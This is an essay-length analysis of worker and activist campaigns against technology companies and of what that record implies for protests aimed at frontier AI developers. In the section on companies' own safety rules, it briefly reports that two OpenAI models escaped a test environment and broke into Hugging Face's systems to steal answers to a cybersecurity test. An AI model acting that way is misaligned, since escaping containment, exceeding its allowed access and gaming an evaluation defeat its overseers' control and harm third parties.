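Boag and colleagues also describe a concession that required companies to give up almost nothing. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, 2,843 tech workers pledged not to help build a registry of Muslims, and companies including Google, Apple and Microsoft made similar commitments. The administration never pursued the registry, so no company had to turn down a contract for it.

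Polaroid and GitHub are awkward cases because both refused for a long time to drop customers worth very little to them. They probably feared setting a precedent. But if we consider precedent only after a company has refused, we can't test that explanation. It is fairer to ask beforehand whether the company or its parent has larger contracts of the same kind. By that test, GitHub should have refused, because its parent, Microsoft, had a much larger ICE contract, and Chef should have yielded. Google's exit from Maven still fits poorly, because managers expected far more business to follow.

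### Scarce workers and code

Google employees withheld labor by refusing work as well as by resigning over Maven. Boag and colleagues report that a team of influential software engineers, whom coworkers called the Group of Nine, refused to build an "air gap", which would have physically separated machines holding government data from Google's other machines. Google needed the air gap to bid for secure government contracts and would have been at a major disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft without it.

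The nine engineers were therefore threatening far more business than the $9 million Maven contract. Their refusal was also direct action in the strict sense, unlike the petition that 4,000 people signed. The refusal may help explain why Google gave up work it expected to be so valuable. But the petition, the resignations and the press coverage came in the same few months, so nobody can say how much the refusal added.

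Chef is the other good example, because its product depended on code that a former employee could withdraw. In 2026 Google still depended on researchers who were hard to replace, but the one engineer known to have stopped work over its Pentagon agreement was not building Gemini. Workers who are hard to replace put little pressure on a company if they keep working, or if they leave one at a time after it has signed the agreement they oppose.

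There is strong evidence that two campaigns won because people withheld scarce labor or code, but the other nine successful campaigns in the table did not depend on this.

### Proof of a broken rule

Polaroid and Microsoft both resisted a broad moral demand, then acted after journalists produced evidence that somebody had broken a specific rule. Polaroid's distributor had violated the company's ban on government sales, and an Israeli military unit had violated Microsoft's terms of service. Such evidence probably also makes it easier for a company to concede. Microsoft could punish one customer for a breach without accepting that it should stop working for armies.

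Evidence of misuse also helped persuade city councils to drop Flock, but in those cases it was often the police who had broken the rules. In San Diego, though, the police said the use that caused the scandal was authorized. Most of the other winning campaigns could not cite a broken rule. Google had not promised to stay out of Kreuzberg, and it made its weapons pledge only after the revolt over Maven.

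Project Nimbus shows how a company can use a contract to protect itself from protesters' demands. Under the leaked terms, Google could not have cut off an Israeli agency even if a breach were proven. Abdalla (2025) argues in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* that companies have learned from earlier campaigns to punish activists and to sign contracts that they can't cancel under pressure from workers. Google had also dropped its weapons pledge before it signed the Pentagon agreement in 2026, so critics could no longer accuse it of breaking that pledge.

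### What protest does to share prices

Fifteen cases are too few to tell four explanations apart, particularly when several apply to the same case. Researchers have studied much larger samples of protests and boycotts, but most of those targeted companies very different from Palantir or Flock.

In 2007 Brayden King and Sarah Soule published an analysis of 342 protests against publicly traded American companies between 1962 and 1990, drawn from New York Times reports. For each protest, they used the preceding 239 days to estimate how the company's shares normally moved with the market, then compared the expected and actual returns over 26 days around the protest. On average, shares did 1.03 percent worse than expected.

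That figure shrinks to 0.40 percent without the 68 protests that coincided with other important company news, such as an acquisition. The smaller estimate is only marginally statistically significant. Even so, a fall that size would take $400 million off the value of a $100 billion company, far more than a brief blockade costs in lost work.

King and Soule also compared 255 of the protests with one another. Compared with protests that raised neither labor nor consumer issues, returns were about 4 percentage points lower when the issue was labor and 5.6 points lower when it was consumers' interests. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further fall of about 0.1 points. Neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott made a clear difference.

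Investors seem to react when they learn something new from a protest about people the company relies on. If so, employee protests over a military contract might worry investors more than protests by outsiders would. But the study excluded union-sponsored events, and only about 2 percent of its protests concerned moral issues, so it offers little direct evidence about campaigns against military contracts. Companies that had already received a lot of press coverage suffered less, so protests should hurt Google, Amazon and Microsoft less.

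### Which boycotts win

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied whether boycotts won concessions, rather than whether they lowered share prices, using boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and this attention had a stronger effect on companies whose reputations had recently declined.

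King also studied share prices during boycotts from the same period. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that the sample covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies and that about 25 percent won a concession. Shares fell by an average of half a percent after the announcement, and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. Companies with a high reputation attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as companies outside Fortune's reputation ranking.

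These results suggest that embarrassment matters more than lost sales. King says in *Do Boycotts Work?* (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research) that a typical boycott has little effect on revenue. Some do cause large losses, however. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) cites a 2009 boycott during which Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales. Media coverage may not cause all the concessions that follow it, because reporters also pay more attention to a boycott that seems to be working.

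The boycotts studied in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) differ a great deal from the campaigns in the table. Religious grievances prompted 23 percent of the boycotts, racial discrimination 13 percent and labor issues 10 percent. One successful boycott made Toyota withdraw an advertisement that Jesse Jackson called racist, a much easier concession than leaving a seven-year government contract.

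The findings should apply best to technology companies with a public image to protect. Ring, which sells doorbell cameras to households, canceled its partnership with Flock within days of a backlash against its Super Bowl advertisement. The findings apply much less to Palantir, whose immigration business depends on government agencies rather than shoppers.

Government customers can also react in the opposite way from consumers. McDonnell found that boycotts reduced companies' government contracts, apparently because officials avoided controversial firms. In the dispute over military AI, Pentagon officials distrusted Google because it had once yielded to protesters, and they punished Anthropic for refusing their terms. A company that depends on government customers may protect its reputation with them by refusing protesters' demands.

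### Newer research on tech workers

Research published since 2020 covers technology companies more directly but seldom measures whether campaigns succeed. Boag and colleagues classified 150 actions from an archive of tech workers' protests and found that 73 were letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. They chose three successful campaigns to examine closely, so their paper can't show how often each tactic fails.

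Abdalla searched American newspapers for worker actions at Google and Microsoft up to March 2025 and found 153. Leaks to the press and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 percent. Abdalla says victories have become rarer but doesn't count them. The claim does match the contrast between Maven and Google's 2026 agreement. The paper's ratings of each tactic's impact reflect the opinions of a handful of activists rather than measured effects.

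*Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) found that when workers took part in activism over social issues, labor activism became more likely at the same company six months to a year later. Working together built solidarity among employees, and the resulting conflict with managers pushed them toward organizing. DeepMind's union drive, which began after the fight over military contracts, fits that pattern. A campaign can therefore fail to win its demand and still leave workers better organized. It can also make organizing harder, as Google's firings and restrictions on internal discussion show.

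*Do social movements improve corporate behavior?* (McDonnell, 2021) cites a study of campaigns against sweatshops in which concessions won through confrontation were less likely to spread to companies that nobody had targeted. Maven is an extreme example, since Palantir took over the work. Facial recognition was a partial exception, since IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all stopped or suspended sales in June 2020. By then, critics had spent years attacking the technology across the industry.

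### Property damage and radical flanks

The radical flank effect is the effect, helpful or harmful, that a movement's most disruptive wing has on its moderate wing. A company that fears the disruptive wing may prefer to deal with the moderates, but it may also use a single act of vandalism to discredit the whole movement.

The experiments seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. *The Activist's Dilemma*, by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, found that extreme protest reduces popular support for social movements. But according to Abdalla's summary, a 2022 study by Simpson, Feinberg and Willer found that radical flanks increase support for moderates. Both can be true if people come to dislike the radicals and find the moderates more reasonable by comparison.

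Something similar may have happened in Britain in November 2022, when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week. In surveys of 1,415 people before and after the protest, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. The surveys covered a real protest rather than an invented one, but they had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about it. In *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, moderate climate activists gained public support by distancing themselves from radicals.

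Historical evidence is mixed as well. Abdalla, who wants tech workers to develop a radical flank, cites Haines's finding that radicals helped moderates in the American civil rights movement. Abdalla also cites Tompkins, who found that violent flanks brought more repression without necessarily preventing progress. Boag and colleagues cite Stephan and Chenoweth, who found that nonviolent movements against oppressive governments were twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. Critics say Stephan and Chenoweth chose their cases badly. A company deciding whether to renew a contract is also in a very different position from a government facing a revolt.

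People damaged property in three of the campaigns in the table. In Oakland, someone broke a shuttle's window, which gave the companies' lobby group something to condemn and brought no known gains. In Berlin, vandals painted Google's building, and across the United States, people destroyed Flock cameras. Opponents won in both places, but two years of protest in Berlin and crowded council meetings in American cities explain those wins at least as well as the damage does. Only a few towns have linked a decision about cameras to vandalism or theft.

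The Berlin campaign comes closest to a helpful flank effect. Google described its opponents as a loud group that refused to talk, then gave the space to two organizations that were willing to. However, those organizations were outsiders who benefited from a fight others had started, not the campaign's moderate wing.

Public opinion matters most where elected officials decide, so vandalism is a greater risk in campaigns against cameras and data centers than in a dispute inside a company. Flock's chief executive tried to portray all the company's critics as lawless, but DeFlock's insistence on legal protest made that harder to believe, which is consistent with the Austrian experiment. Even where elected officials decide, the side with more public support can lose. Most New York voters wanted Amazon's headquarters, but its opponents won.

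### Famous campaigns and likely decisions

Eleven of the 15 campaigns succeeded, almost three times the rate King found for boycotts. Technology companies are probably not that much easier to defeat. The table counts even small, partial concessions as successes and contains campaigns that became famous, often because they won.

Suppose 10 of every 100 campaigns succeed, and newspapers report every success but only one failure in ten. Readers would hear about 10 successes and nine failures, and think protest works more than half the time. King's 25 percent has the same weakness, because the sample includes only boycotts that reached a national newspaper.

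Even systematic searches miss many actions. FASPE, an ethics fellowship program, counts 506 actions by tech workers between 1969 and 2022 in the archive that Boag and colleagues used. Abdalla compared a list of Google and Microsoft actions with that archive and found only about 40 percent overlap. Both lists rely mainly on news reports, so a petition that managers quietly ignored may appear in neither.

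This bias can distort explanations of why campaigns succeed, as well as estimates of how often they do. Reporters like leaked documents, so campaigns with proof of a broken rule are more likely to become known, whether or not the proof changed anything. The organizational scholar Jerry Davis doubts that researchers can ever settle whether movements improve companies. He pointed out that nobody can assign protests to companies at random and that failed employee activism rarely becomes public, according to *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Georgallis, 2021), a summary of the seminar where Soule also spoke.

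Another possibility is that protesters only hastened decisions that were already likely. San Francisco's shuttle permits are the clearest case, since officials had drafted the plan five months before the first blockade. Google was also talking to charities in Berlin well before activists occupied its building, although local discontent seems to have prompted those talks. Some of the data centers that residents blocked might have failed anyway for lack of electricity.

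The same doubt is much weaker for Maven, because Google was planning to expand its military work when employees objected. It is also weak for most Flock contracts, because police generally wanted to keep the cameras and many councils had approved them without much argument.

Polaroid falls in between. Kodak left South Africa in 1986, as growing pressure drove out many American companies, and Polaroid would probably have left by then too. If so, its workers and the journalists who exposed its distributor brought the withdrawal forward by up to nine years. The earlier exit helped other campaigners, who could point to a major company that had already left.

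## How far the record applies to frontier AI developers

Polaroid took seven years to leave South Africa, which brought it very little business. Protesters at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are asking for far more. Most of these protesters want OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their rivals to stop improving their main product.

### Three versions of the demand

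PauseAI directs its demand for a pause mostly at governments. PauseAI (2024) proposed that nobody train systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. One test of "more powerful" was whether training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that today's leading models passed long ago. The group says it can't expect companies or countries to pause for long while competitors continue, so it wants a treaty, with an international agency to approve large training runs.

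Stop AI wants governments to destroy every model as capable as GPT-4, disband companies that make nothing else and ban such models permanently. It also wants to limit all neural networks, the software behind modern AI, to 10^12 training operations. A recent phone can perform that many in about a second, so the limit would rule out most AI in everyday use.

Stop the AI Race, which organized marches in San Francisco in March and July 2026, makes a narrower demand. It wants the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing development of more powerful models if every other major company credibly does the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admires the demand's elegance and would not have joined a march against AI in general.

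A company that drops one contract or site can continue the rest of its business, as Google did after Maven and Amazon did after Queens. If a company stopped training better models, it could keep selling its old ones, but customers would soon leave for rivals that hadn't stopped. Protesters who make the conditional demand deal with this problem by asking companies to act together, as Austin's chain stores had wanted to.

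A conditional pledge to pause AI development is also easy to make, because it commits no company to anything until all the others agree. According to Stop The AI Race, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. Technology companies' promises in 2016 not to build a registry of Muslims were similarly easy to make. A pledge from every chief executive could help to start negotiations, but development would not stop until every company, including those in China, had joined and somebody could check compliance.

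### Who could order a halt

Residents stopped Flock's cameras and some data centers because a council had to approve them, but no council has to approve the training of an AI model. Michael Trazzi, the organizer of Stop the AI Race, nevertheless called a march to San Francisco's City Hall to ask the mayor and supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause in the city. Even if they agreed, companies could move the work, as Beale did when it built outside Tucson without the city's water. Most of the computers they use are already outside San Francisco. Masley, who writes about data centers and also worries about advanced AI, thinks frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses and knows of no local ban that has affected one.

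The federal government has more power. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These interventions affected releases rather than training, and officials acted out of their own alarm at what the models could do. The government also wants frontier models for its military and punished Anthropic for limiting their use, so protesters would have to persuade it to restrict its own suppliers.

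### What a blockade would cost

Frontier AI developers would currently lose a lot by conceding to protesters and lose little from disruption, and Luders's model predicts that such targets will resist. Stop AI claims in its proposal that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly barricading company offices and data centers. But when protesters block an office, engineers can work from home and training runs continue at data centers in other states. Blocking a data center for weeks might cause real trouble, because it needs technicians and deliveries, but police would probably remove a small group long before then.

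An organizer's essay, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), said that the sit-in it announced for that October would be a "thorn in OpenAI's side" and attract public attention, but that many other communities would have to do the rest. This smaller aim is more realistic, since the San Francisco shuttle blockades also attracted reporters without disrupting much work.

Stop AI bases its optimism on two precedents. One is research finding that peaceful movements very often overthrow tyrannical governments once 3.5 percent of the population takes part, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. The March 2026 protest outside Anthropic drew dozens according to *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), and at most a couple of hundred according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The other precedent is Just Stop Oil,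 whose roadblocks Stop AI credits with ending new oil and gas licenses in Britain. But the Labour Party had promised that policy before it won the 2024 election, so the roadblocks are only one possible cause.

### Researchers who are hard to replace

AI companies depend on a few specialists much more than Amazon or Palantir depends on any particular engineer. Brookings' *Researchers united* cites a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. Staff at OpenAI used the company's dependence on them in November 2023, after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse, and Altman was back within days.

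But those employees wanted the company to continue, whereas a pause would require them to stop work they had chosen and were paid extremely well to do. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely thinks AI workers can influence whether their bosses sign a Pentagon contract, but doesn't expect them to stop their employers from building AI that replaces human labor. The nearest precedent for stopping a product is Project Dragonfly, Google's planned censored search engine for China. Abdalla counts its cancellation as a result of worker action, but Google had not launched Dragonfly and could do without it.

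Organizers of the DeepMind union have considered a "research strike", which would directly slow progress on Gemini, the main product. Lovely explains that staff would avoid work likely to improve Gemini significantly but continue with minor updates, so the union could announce the strike without managers being able to tell who was taking part. Nobody has tried this on a large scale, and DeepMind staff would be striking over military work and ethical oversight rather than for a pause in AI development.

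This bargaining power may not last. Lovely argues that once AI can do AI research, companies will be able to replace their scarcest workers with computer chips. Nolan reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its own software. Choosing what to build is still harder to automate than writing the code, so researchers probably have some time left, but their bargaining power will shrink as they wait.

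### Rules that companies enforce on themselves

Polaroid and Microsoft acted after reporters showed that somebody had broken a specific rule. OpenAI has pledged that if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, the company will pause development until it can build better controls, and this rule could matter in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the critical threshold, but by the end of that month OpenAI had not said whether it had.

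Microsoft could deal with its breach by punishing a customer, but OpenAI would have to rule against itself, under a policy that it wrote and can change. Google's history with DeepMind suggests that such arrangements can be weak. Lovely writes that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to keep DeepMind's technology away from militaries and to let an independent ethics board oversee any artificial general intelligence, but the board met only once. Evidence that a company has broken its own safety rule may therefore do more to persuade lawmakers than to persuade the company.

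### The backlash to OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

In early 2026, protesters quickly got a frontier AI developer to change something. On Friday 27 February, Altman publicly backed Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) recounts that he announced OpenAI's own deal hours later. Critics doubted that the deal prevented mass surveillance of Americans or the use of autonomous weapons.

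Some of the pressure came from staff. More than 100 employees at OpenAI and nearly 1,000 at Google signed a letter against the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Customers also reacted, and uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent, according to data in eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. US downloads fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday.

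On Monday 2 March, Altman told employees that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He had approached Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to rework it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). That day OpenAI published new language, which can be compared with the original clauses in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026):

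| Subject | Published on 28 February | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Monitoring Americans with it prohibited |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded | Would need a new agreement |
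| Autonomous weapons | No independent control by AI where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The line about purchased data was the most important change. The government can legally buy people's locations and browsing histories from data brokers, and an AI model could combine them into a detailed file on each person. The original ban covered only "private information", which arguably left such data out.

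The new terms still have gaps. They forbid "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, which might not cover information about Americans that the military collects while watching someone else. The ban also begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", so lawyers could argue over whether it prohibits anything the law allows. When Axios reported the changes, nobody had formally signed them. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract.

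The backlash almost certainly caused the renegotiation. OpenAI reopened its own agreement within three days, and Altman's admission was embarrassing enough to be good evidence. Staff, customers and outside experts all objected that weekend, so nobody can say which group mattered most. The best-known resignation, by Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and robotics, came too late to influence the renegotiation. She announced on 7 March that she had left over the deal (Oreskovic, 2026). She was also not one of the scarce researchers on whom OpenAI's models depend, according to a correction in The Decoder's *OpenAI's hardware and robotics chief quits over military deal* (2026).

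OpenAI gave up very little. It kept the contract, and the extra words were easy to grant because the Pentagon said it had never intended to spy on Americans. The Pentagon also needed a replacement for Anthropic, so OpenAI could ask for changes. The episode therefore fits the earlier pattern in which companies yield when they lose little by it. The change still had some value. In May Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection from mass surveillance, whereas Google's later agreement did not.

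The boycott's lasting effect on OpenAI is harder to see. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the organizers, QuitGPT, claimed more than 2.5 million participants. That is less than 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, and it includes people who only shared news of the boycott. ChatGPT's share of daily users among leading chatbot apps fell to 38.7 percent in March, but it had been falling for months. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports that downloads rose 8 percent from February.

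Anthropic's Claude gained more clearly. Apptopia found that its share of US daily users rose from 1.5 percent in January to 13.1 percent in April. In surveys by the research organization Epoch AI, Claude was the only AI service whose use rose significantly between early March and early April, and its rise was barely significant. Claude's share of the website visits referred by chatbots slipped back in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all-time low* (2026). The dispute probably won Claude many users, some of whom stayed. It also showed how quickly customers can switch chatbots, which is one reason an AI company would be afraid to pause alone.

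### Executives who fear their own product

Palantir's leaders defend their work for ICE. By contrast, many people who run frontier AI developers say that their technology could be catastrophic, and some want help slowing it down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed. Signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

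The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later. Signing also didn't deprive the companies of anything they needed. Still, the tools the signatories asked for include ways to verify that rivals have slowed down, and a conditional pause would be worth little without them.

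Amodei and Altman both later called for the government to intervene in pacing frontier development. Trazzi organized the march on City Hall because the federal government had not responded to their calls. Protesters can fairly say that company leaders have moved toward their position, but there is little evidence that protest caused the change. The July statement came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, which had alarmed people throughout the industry.

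Public opinion is another reason for protesters to be hopeful. An NBC News poll cited by Transformer found that voters had an even more negative net opinion of AI than of ICE. Frontier developers also need new data centers, and local opposition could reduce the supply from 2028 onward.

But human extinction, the danger that most concerns these protesters, is hard to organize around because they have no concrete harm to show people yet, and the harm would fall on everyone rather than on one town or workforce. Hunter and Williams could show people an identity card, and people in Saline Township could point to a field. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Concessions that do nothing to slow AI down may satisfy people who dislike it because of its effect on their jobs or electricity bills.

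### Joining the data-center fights

AI safety writers disagree about whether to ally with data-center opponents, who are numerous and angry and can appeal to local councils with the power to reject projects. The question became more pressing in March 2026, when *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, presented a national halt to construction as a way "to ensure the safety of humanity".

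*Why not take the AI fight to the ground* argues for joining in and asking for something in return. For example, a county's data-center ban might include a clause forbidding companies to release untested models there. According to the essay, companies would probably fight such a clause, and its main value would be in making people think about what "untested" means. One reader objected that a banned data center could move elsewhere.

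AI safety activists and opponents of data centers already march together. Trazzi quotes the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants come from "random anti-data-center-type groups". *You should come to the AI protest* welcomes them and expresses the hope that meeting people worried about catastrophic risks will win them over. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence without allies. Anton Leicht, a researcher, fears that a broad movement would drop existential risk in favor of whatever draws a crowd, and predicts in the same article that it would "muddy the policy conversation". Existential risk ranks low in polls, which supports both of them because it means that the cause needs allies and that those allies have other priorities.

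Masley thinks the data-center backlash is neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety. He argues that restrictions would mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while the largest training runs continued, and that a politician who had backed a moratorium might feel no need to regulate the models themselves. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere.

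That figure is very rough. Multiplying it by 50 states gives a delay of 10 to 21 days, while *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* suggests that a year-long national freeze might cause a delay of "a matter of months". The essay still opposes the bill, because the bill could make AI safety look like a left-wing environmental cause and turn Republicans against later rules. This risk seems smaller at the local level, where data-center opponents come from both parties.

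In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) raise a different worry, that focusing on data centers obscures the power and wealth of the companies behind them. An alliance probably makes more sense for winning votes for national rules than for blocking particular data centers.

### After the attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and the group said none of them explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to Stop AI, he stopped posting there after being told it would. Both organizations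 condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

Peaceful groups lost time and reputation because of the attack. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, was traveling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking about it. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), she describes being "smeared" by the connection. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, argued that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even without a call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, cautioned against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology.

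PauseAI had a good answer to its critics because it had already broken with people who wanted to go further. Elmore says she expelled Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, over their support for illegal civil disobedience. Stop AI was more open to criticism, although it too rejects violence. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Goldman writes that the group then lost momentum.

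The attack on Altman's home doesn't seem to have kept people away from protests, since hundreds marched in San Francisco three months later. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members became anxious about being associated with the attack. She thinks it made nonviolent organizing more important, because organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". Transformer makes a similar argument from the climate movement, which grew for decades while warning of catastrophe, without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.
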